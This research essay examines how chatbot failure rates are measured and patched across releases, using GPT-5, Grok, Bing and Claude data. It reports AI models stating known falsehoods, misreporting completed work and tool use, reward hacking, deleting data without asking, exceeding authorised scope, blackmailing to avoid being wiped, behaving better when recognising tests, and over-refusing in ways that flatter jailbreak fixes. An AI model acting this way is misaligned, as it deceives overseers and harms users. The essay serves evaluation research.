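Even the highest of these is about one answer in 900, which fits the premise that chatbots mostly behave acceptably. Dishonesty was more common. In 322 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 stated as fact something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning. It misrepresented whether it had completed the work in 259, concealed uncertainty in 247 and misreported its use of tools in 207. Each of these behaviors makes an answer look better than it is, so raters who judge by appearances would reward it. But the figures for different categories came from different graders with different error rates, so comparisons between categories are rough.

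If OpenAI had only been accumulating fixes, and people had kept using ChatGPT in the same way, the rates should have fallen and stayed down. The rate for non-violent wrongdoing did, but the rate for hate tripled, then halved, then doubled. The first rise, from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, is unlikely to be due to chance, because those rates correspond to roughly 23 and 76 flagged answers in samples of 200,000. Of the nine content categories that Williams and colleagues compare across all four releases, six were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.

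Lost fixes or complaints about needless refusals could explain the apparent rise, as they could the reversals in other tests. Timing could also contribute, because the GPT-5 figures are averages over its first 14 weeks, while the GPT-5.4 figures cover two early weeks. If OpenAI was reducing failures after each launch, the longer window makes GPT-5 look better than it was at the start and accounts for some of the rise.

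### Giving two models the same conversations

Part of the zigzag might also come from the users. Deployment simulation can test this by giving an older and a newer model the same conversations. Williams and colleagues list the simulated rates for both models at every release step. Each cell below gives the older model's rate, then the newer model's, both on conversations from when the older model was in service.

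| Conversations from | Models compared | Hate | Harassment | Non-violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 12.2, 20.2 | 27.5, 38.6 | 27.9, 21.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 37.9, 27.6 | 34.2, 29.2 | 30.4, 22.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 14.3, 25.1 | 37.6, 36.5 | 19.7, 12.0 |

In the last column, the newer model does better in every comparison, by 24%, 27% and 39%. OpenAI's models seem to have become steadily less willing to help with non-violent crime, regardless of what users were asking for. For hate, the models themselves alternately improved and got worse.

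The conversations mattered as well. GPT-5.1 produced hate at a rate of 20.2 when it answered GPT-5's conversations and 37.9 when it answered its own. The threefold rise in the simulated rate between the two releases splits into two factors:

r(5.1→5.1) / r(5→5) = [ r(5.1→5) / r(5→5) ] × [ r(5.1→5.1) / r(5.1→5) ] ≈ 1.7 × 1.9

The first factor comes from the change of model and the second from the change of conversations. The second may not be due to users alone. A saved conversation includes the assistant's earlier answers, so GPT-5.1 was partly continuing exchanges it had steered. These rates also rest on few flagged answers, and a simulation can be wrong: this one puts GPT-5.1's harassment rate on its own conversations at 34.2, less than half the 70.4 that graders found in real use.

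The first factor is still the best measure here of release quality (see the previous section), because the date, the users and the grading are the same for both models. Like any such measure, it includes the effect of inherited fixes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation usually predicted the direction of change when a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The content categories that also have hard prompts had 13 such changes over the three release steps. The simulation got 12 right (92%) and the hard prompts got 7 (54%). This gap slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where the tested models all had a perfect score and the prompts could not predict a direction. Without those three changes, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the hard prompts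 got seven. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the hard prompts got 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or about 7.

The main hypothesis failed, however. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the claim that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than simply assuming that every rate would stay where GPT-5.2 had left it. They scored a forecast p against K flagged answers out of N with

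−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

where a lower score is better, since it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation won in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its largest loss was on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 per 100,000, GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and the real figure was 322. It did very well on misreported tool use, forecasting 198 when the old rate was 65 and the real one 207.

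The researchers point out that the simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. This is of limited use because nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. There was more support for a second hypothesis, that simulation would estimate rates better than the hard prompts (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected the calculation after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

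Contrary to the main hypothesis, a new release mostly misbehaves about as often as the last one, so whatever keeps the rates low must carry over from release to release. Either a stable training recipe or a stock of old fixes would do that.

GPT-5.4 is also the only release for which anyone has checked forecasts made without knowledge of the results, and even those forecasts used a method that was improved after the release. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), then changed the method too much to check them fairly.

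### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

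Williams and colleagues traced the error by having GPT-5.4 answer its own conversations in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between the simulated rate, r(5.4→5.4), and the real rate must come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the large errors came from this source. With perfect surroundings, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

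Tools are harder to imitate than plain conversation because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. For coding work, the researchers had another language model write the tools' replies. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the model writing the replies could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool replies and read-only network services.

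The patching explanation predicts that new kinds of failure will be common at launch, and calculator hacking was a new kind. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any tracked form of dishonesty or similar misbehaviour in any of the releases, which fits the prediction. But it is the only significant new kind that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT over the whole period, and I might have expected a generally unreliable training method to produce more. I would not put much weight on either observation.

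The fault's rate later rose from 11 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4. In July 2026, OpenAI saw no cases in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. That result is less reassuring because an earlier version of the same method missed most of the cases in GPT-5.4.

### Variation within a single release

A release's failure rate changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues compared weekly figures and found that the median variation within a release was greater than the median difference between consecutive releases. The differences between releases were larger than the variation within them only in the most changeable categories, roughly the top quarter. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little time.

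They warn that OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly changes reflect both shifts in use and changes to the product. Some of the variation may also be chance. If the weekly figures come from the same samples as the overall rates, GPT-5 contributed about 15,000 conversations a week, and a category at 11 per 100,000 would produce only one or two flagged answers a week. Anyone measuring a launch failure rate should therefore use the same window after each release and publish the weekly counts with a dated record of fixes.

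### What outsiders can measure

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, but outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

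In a larger comparison covering five models and 19 categories, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is precise enough to distinguish a fault that affects one answer in 300 from one that affects one in 100,000, but not to detect a fix that halves a rate. The errors were far larger for six categories involving tools and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

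Graders at OpenAI can also read a model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error of the WildChat estimates for the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though estimates of concealed uncertainty worsened much more.

Sheahan and Carroll used a looser method to rank 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it judged misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but o3 is also OpenAI's, so this does little to rule out that bias. They also accessed the models through the companies' APIs, so the ranking may not hold for the consumer apps. Nobody has yet checked whether the other companies' WildChat rates match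 the rates in their real traffic.

WildChat has also been public since 2024, so a developer could have trained a newer model on it. The newer model's good score might then be partly due to training on the test data.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tester grades N randomly chosen answers and finds no failures. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives pN ≈ 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/N.

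The limit is 30 per 100,000 for a test of 10,000 answers and 3 per 100,000 for a test of 100,000. A model with GPT-5.4's rate of non-violent wrongdoing, 11.4 per 100,000, would produce no such failures in a test of 10,000 answers about 32% of the time. The limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/N.

Comparing two releases takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 235,000 answers from each model. Detecting the fall in non-violent wrongdoing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, would take about six million from each model. That fall could easily be due to chance, judging only by the rates in real use.

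These tests can't measure how often very rare disasters happen. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A clean result also applies only to the kind of use the tester sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model never attacked two decoy targets planted in a hacking exercise, and cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks.

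### What a low launch rate leaves out

A launch rate describes the whole product. The real-use figures for the GPT-5 releases include the effect of OpenAI's filters, so a well-behaved service could contain a less well-behaved model. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI published forecasts for the model without those other safeguards. The harassment forecasts, 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, aren't directly comparable because OpenAI changed its simulation in between. When it ran both models through the newer version, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content up by 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol and bad responses about mental health down by roughly as much.

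Low failure rates in chat may also not carry over to other work. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra later received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Inherited fixes also lower the launch rate, as does everything the developer does to a model before anyone outside the company sees it. OpenAI says it has already used deployment simulation to guide fixes and release decisions. For Astra, it added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

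Selection of this kind can make a recipe look far more reliable than it is. If a recipe produces a model with a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 half the time and 100 per 100,000 the other half, its average is 55. A developer that tests every candidate and releases only the good ones will always have a launch rate of 10, even without patching any released model. Readers would need to know how many candidates the developer repaired or discarded, and how badly those candidates behaved, before crediting the recipe with that rate.

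## Measuring what developers change after release

Fixes made after launch are easier to study than those carried over from earlier releases, because people used the same release before and after each fix. Finding that these fixes had little effect would not rule out patching as the reason a chatbot behaves well, since the developer may be saving its fixes for the next release.

### The before-and-after design

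The tester starts by compiling a dated list of changes from release notes, published system prompts and incident reports. For each change, the tester should note whether the developer altered the model's weights, the system prompt or the surrounding product, for example by adding a filter.

The tester then writes two sets of prompts, one for the behaviour the developer was trying to fix and one for a behaviour the fix should not have affected, and does not change them afterwards. The tester runs both sets on the service shortly before the change and again shortly after it, saves the answers, and has them all graded together in random order. If the two batches were graded separately, a grader who had become stricter in between could make a good fix look useless.

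If F is the failure rate on the first set and C the rate on the comparison set, the estimated effect of the fix is

D = (F_after − F_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that shifted both rates equally, such as a general update released the same day.

Suppose a chatbot often invents legal citations and its developer announces a fix. A tester collects 1,000 answers for each cell of this table, which uses hypothetical figures.

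| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 12% | 5% | −7 points |
| Inaccurate summaries | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

An estimated five of the seven points come from the fix. If the answers are independent, the 95% range is about 1.7 to 8.3 points, so even 4,000 graded answers give only a rough estimate.

The method assumes that without the fix both rates would have moved by the same number of points. Nobody can observe this directly, but if several samples from before the fix show the two rates already drifting apart, the comparison is a bad one. The fix may also affect the comparison set. If training against invented citations also made the model more careful with summaries, the fix caused the two-point change there, and subtracting it understates the fix's effect.

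### A simple repair curve

To see how far patching could go in total, one can fit a curve to a release's failure rate at each age a:

r(a) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞) · e^(−ka)

r₀ is the failure rate at launch, k is the speed of repair, and r∞ is the floor that patching never gets below. The curve assumes that the developer removes a constant fraction of the remaining fixable failures each week. In an invented example with a launch rate of 80 failures per 100,000 answers, a floor of 20 and k = 0.1 per week, the rate falls to 42 after ten weeks, and patching could eventually remove 75% of the launch failures. If good behavior comes from training, that share should be small and the launch rate low.

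Early data can't distinguish slow repairs that eventually remove many failures from fast repairs that soon stop removing them. If the floor were 60 and k were 0.3, the invented release would also start at 80 and at first improve by 6 a week. After two weeks the two curves are at 69 and 71, too close for any realistic test to separate. After ten weeks they are at 42 and 61, but by then the developer may be about to replace the release.

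The idea comes from software engineering. In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a model in which a program contains a finite number of hidden faults. Testers find them at a rate proportional to how many are left, and programmers remove each one without adding others. The failure rate in the Goel–Okumoto model falls exponentially toward zero because programmers eventually remove every fault.

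This curve doesn't fit chatbots very well. A chatbot's fault is rarely a separate piece that someone can delete, and training against it can make another fault worse. People also run into the most common failures first, so the failure rate tends to fall quickly and then flatten, and a curve fitted to the first few weeks will predict too few failures in later ones. A developer can also add a serious fault after launch, as OpenAI did with the GPT‑4o update it had to roll back, and this curve can't represent the resulting rise and fall in failures.

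### GPT-5 and conversations about distress

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures for one fix. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, replacing the GPT-5 version of 15 August, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that after the update, answers in real use fell short of the company's standards 65% less often both in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about suicide and self-harm. The estimated drop was about 80% in conversations where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

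OpenAI changed the product as well as the weights. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending some sensitive conversations to other models. It announced the rerouting on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). By the end of that month the company was testing it, according to a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Simon Willison (2025). The figures from real use therefore don't isolate the effect of retraining, and for self-harm OpenAI credits the new safeguards and the new model together. Rates also vary from week to week within a release, and OpenAI gives only a single percentage for each category.

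Tests on fixed prompts come closer to isolating the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both versions' scores on 13 sets of hard prompts. Four concern the behaviour OpenAI was trying to fix. The other nine, on subjects such as hate, extremism and help with crime, can serve as the comparison. The table converts the scores to failure rates and subtracts the average change in those nine.

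| Test set | August version | October version | Change in points | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −65.3 | −60.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −46.9 | −41.9 |
| Self-harm: intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −8.5 | −3.5 |
| Average of nine others | 19.6% | 14.6% | −5.0 | |

The first two improvements are far too large for a general upgrade to explain. The self-harm results are much less clear. Measured in percentage points, they improved hardly more than the average for subjects the update didn't target. Measured proportionally, failures fell by 47% and 44% on the self-harm sets and by 26% across the other nine, so after allowing for the general improvement, the fix reduced self-harm failures by about a quarter. I think the proportional measure is fairer here, because a category with a starting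 failure rate of 12.6% has little room to fall, but a tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

The self-harm results also depend on the choice of comparison. Failures on extremism rose slightly, while failures on exploitative sexual content fell by 12.5 points, more than on either self-harm set, perhaps because OpenAI had been working on that problem as well. The mental-health result would stay above 50 points whichever one of the nine comparison categories was used, but the self-harm results could be positive or negative.

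The new version did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a quiz of about four thousand factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI also tested a later feature that summarises earlier signs of risk so that ChatGPT can recognise danger that builds up over time. It compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found that the answers were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. Evaluating a fix requires this kind of comparison, though OpenAI did the testing itself.

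Selection probably exaggerates the two biggest gains, because OpenAI also built these sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. It reran the August version on them, which removes most of the effect of bad luck. A model that failed just as often overall, though on different cases, would still score better.

OpenAI also tracked the model's performance using the same detailed guides to good and bad responses that it had written and used in training. If a guide is wrong about what helps someone in distress, a model that follows it more closely still scores higher. Independent clinicians provided a partial check. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT‑4o, but that comparison doesn't measure the October change. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the network they came from had also written ideal answers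 for OpenAI.

Even if the fix works as well as reported, it does little to explain why chatbots behave acceptably most of the time. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%. Together these make up at most 0.09% of messages. If the bad answers being fixed occur only in reply to those messages, even a perfect fix could lower the overall failure rate by no more than about 0.09 percentage points. The case for such a fix depends on how much harm a single bad answer can do.

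### Bing's conversation limits

Microsoft's fix for its Bing chatbot in February 2023 left even less evidence of what happened to the model. After a week of public testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave a milder, official account of the Sydney episode, reporting that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

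The cap on conversation length was a change to the product. A model that turns hostile after 15 questions will still do so in a conversation that long, but the cap prevented such conversations. The failure rate per conversation could therefore fall sharply without any improvement in the weights. It would have been useful to compare the first five turns of conversations before and after the cap, since the cap did not affect those turns. If behaviour in them stayed the same while complaints disappeared, the complaints probably stopped because of the cap.

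Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns per session, and by 8 March to ten, with 120 a day. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi attributed the last increase to "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023). That suggests the company had also improved the underlying system, but he gave no failure rates. Microsoft's April account of its safety measures, *The new Bing* (2023), says the company was changing the service daily and also using filters and a system prompt. With so many changes at once, nobody outside the company could have told which of them caused the improvement.

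OpenAI later dealt with a similar weakness by changing the model. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had restored a set of old instructions. Staff noticed bad responses in the morning and ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply in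 an engaging, human way.

xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published a new system prompt. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as saying that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. So the instructions and surrounding code changed, but the weights apparently did not. xAI published no failure rates, although its ablations must have produced some information about them.

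Outsiders who relied on the published prompts would have tested the wrong change. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had just told Grok to treat subjective media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. Willison at first guessed those lines were responsible. But xAI later blamed the line about offending people, which did not appear in the published history. Willison noted that xAI updated its public repository by hand.

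He also passed on an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could fully explain the failure. Bicking said that such an edit can't push other companies' models that far, but he offered no measurements. If he is right, poor training made the failure possible and the instructions triggered it, so the recipe and the prompt interacted. Giving the same three passages to several companies' models would be an easy way to check.

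This repair also should not count as progress since launch, because xAI had introduced the fault, and removing it brought Grok back roughly to where it had been the day before. Counting fixes without subtracting the faults that updates cause makes patching look more productive than it is.

The New York Times tested Grok that month for political slant rather than abuse, repeating its questions as xAI edited the prompts, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. Changing a few lines of a prompt can evidently shift many answers quickly, though not all of them equally.

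A few days later, xAI used the prompt to patch a different fault in its new model, Grok 4, which had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) quotes the added instruction, which tells Grok to answer from independent analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI evidently regarded this as temporary, since a comment in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works," according to The Decoder (2025).

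### When a corrective line disappears

A published prompt history can show when a company adds or drops such a line. Anthropic has the longest useful record. Willison says its archive of Claude's system prompts goes back to July 2024, and he has split it into separate files so readers can see what changed from one model to the next, including between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

However, comparing the texts of the prompts doesn't show what a change did. Suppose the prompt for an old model includes an instruction not to use lists in casual conversation, and the prompt for the next model omits it. Anthropic might have trained the new model to avoid lists without the instruction, so that the patch is now in the weights instead of the prompt. Or it might have decided that lists were fine.

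A tester can separate these possibilities by running each model with and without the line through the developer's API, which lets customers supply their own system prompt. If the old model overuses lists without the line and the new one does not, the correction is now in the weights. If both overuse them, the developer has dropped the fix. The test does not cover filters in the consumer app, and testers can't run it once the developer withdraws the old model.

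### Fortnightly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Most of these cases depend on an announcement from the developer. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also known as JailbreakRadar, instead tested two OpenAI models every two weeks. It used 160 questions that the companies' policies forbid and several established ways of getting round a model's restrictions. Such attacks fall outside ordinary use, but testing at regular intervals would work just as well with everyday prompts.

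On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5" from version 0613 to version 0125, and the success rates of all but one of the attacks fell. Attacks that people had written by hand and shared online mostly stopped working, while the success rates of a few automated ones stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had trained the new version against attacks it already knew about. A better general training method might also produce it, if the handwritten attacks were simply cruder.

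GPT-4 is a useful comparison because its name referred to the same version throughout. The success rates of attacks on it stayed mostly stable, with minor declines for two of them, so a change in the questions or the grading is unlikely to explain the drop for GPT-3.5. However, GPT-4 also did the grading. Its labels matched human judgement on 94.84% of 640 sampled answers, but any drift in GPT-4 could have affected the results for both models.

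The February change came from new weights, and whether it counts as a patch to an existing release depends on how those terms are defined. Customers who asked for "GPT-3.5" got a different model under the same name. Attack success also fluctuated slightly after the switch, while the version number stayed the same. Chu and colleagues suspect minor unannounced updates, but they could not see what OpenAI was doing, and some of the fluctuation may be chance.

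### Incomplete records and self-grading

Regular sampling can reveal an unannounced change, but not what kind of change it was. Even Grok's published instructions were incomplete, and a filter leaves no public text. PolitiFact reports that Grok's own account said xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. xAI did not answer PolitiFact's question about what it had done, and a chatbot's description of its own repairs is poor evidence that they were made.

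Another problem is that nobody can collect more "before" answers once a developer withdraws the old version, which may already be gone by the time a failure becomes widely known. Someone therefore has to sample the live services continually, with a broad set of prompts chosen before anyone knows which faults will matter. Graders can later check the saved answers for a fault that nobody had thought of when the tester collected them.

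For now, developers hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish. OpenAI reported a fix that appears to have worked very well, but a company has much less reason to write about a fix that did nothing. An average of the published effects would therefore exaggerate what a typical patch achieves. Developers could reduce this bias by recording each planned fix and its test before shipping it, and publishing the result either way.

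## Telling a narrow fix from a general improvement

A before-and-after comparison shows whether a fix worked on the failure that prompted it. It doesn't show how far the improvement spreads, which is where the two explanations differ. A tester can measure the spread by running three sets of prompts before and after the fix:

- **Repaired cases** are the ones the developer used to build the fix.
- **Close variants** describe the same situation with different names, details or wording.
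- **Held-out cases** raise the same problem in a setting that the fix never covered.

A narrow patch improves the repaired cases and the close variants but not the held-out cases. Better training should improve all three.

Good held-out cases are hard to choose. If they resemble the repaired cases too closely, any patch will pass, and if they are too different, passing would require the fix to cure an unrelated fault. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) requires held-out cases to involve the same mechanism as the repaired ones but to come from another subject area, set of scenarios or format. On this view, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, and a fix for one need not help the other.

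The tester should also include some harmless requests, because a fix that only made the model refuse more would look perfectly general.

### The transfer ratio

To put sets of different difficulty on one scale, the tester can calculate how much of the possible improvement the fix achieved on each. For a failure rate F, that share is

c = (F_before − F_after) / F_before

and for a score where higher is better, it is the gain divided by the distance from the old score to a perfect one. The transfer ratio is then

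T = c_held-out / c_target

where the target is the set the developer was trying to improve. A ratio near 1 means that the fix helped about as much on the held-out cases as on the target, and a ratio near 0 means that it was narrow. A negative ratio means that the held-out cases got worse.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to resist prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. In one experiment, they scored the agents on a single benchmark, or standard public test, and then tried the winning method on three others.

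| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (the target) | 70.9% | |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% | −0.17 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% | 0.03 |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% | 0.98 |

The researchers had reserved InjecAgent as the held-out test for this fault. If they had used only that test, they would have concluded that the fix was almost completely general. The three ratios average 0.28, which describes none of them well, so it is better to use several held-out sets and report the ratio for each. The ratio is also unreliable when the target barely improved, because the denominator is then small and noisy.

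The same experiment gave a clearer result with jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to do what its developer forbids. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. For the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning method on three new benchmarks, the average score moved by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

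This experiment also showed why it matters to test harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many of them closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while methods that didn't closed 29% and 43%.

### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with its models' blackmail in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with management's approval, and that he is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose him. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

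Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of scenario designed to elicit misbehavior. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included anything about them.

As an obvious first fix, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation.

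The researchers then generated new answers. This time they gave the model extra instructions to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and they deleted these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the earlier ones had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%. The ethical discussion was in the visible answers because the researchers had turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning.

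Next, they tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and discusses what went wrong in an earlier accident and how to speed up approvals. Claude never has to choose between its own goal and its ethics in these conversations, yet 3 million tokens of them (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

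| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies showing good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies that also give reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The last row shows that the advice data hardly helped without its final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. So training on situations unlike the test was not enough by itself, and most of the benefit came from better answers. This somewhat supports the training explanation, because written principles are part of the general recipe. But the advice data wasn't entirely general, because Anthropic's process for generating it began with a summary of the behaviour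 that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

### Behaviour far from the trained scenarios

The blackmail scenarios can't serve as a held-out test for a model trained on near-copies of them, so Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's automated audit. Training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, so the transfer ratio was about zero. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models, though on an older version of the audit.

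Two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had also trained on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. We would expect this pattern from a narrow patch. But released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

Even Sonnet 4.5's result on the blackmail test depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

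Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test also removes a useful warning sign for the developer, while the wider problem remains.

Narrow training data does not always produce a narrow fix, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that misbehaved in many unrelated ways after training on insecure code. A small number of correct examples suppressed the misbehaviour, even when they came from a different field. The researchers caution that this holds only for that type of misalignment. Perhaps the fix spread because all the symptoms had one recent cause, which is probably not true of most faults in a commercial chatbot.

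### Why chat training did not cover tools

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities. They think the third, a gap in the safety training, was mainly responsible. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with Claude. When the model had an email account and faced a threat to its existence, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

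Several results fit this diagnosis:

- Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail.
- Misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new material, so the rewards were probably not causing it.
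- The researchers added descriptions of tools, along with more varied system prompts, to ordinary safety conversations. The model then improved faster on the blackmail-type scenarios, although the tools were of no use in those conversations.

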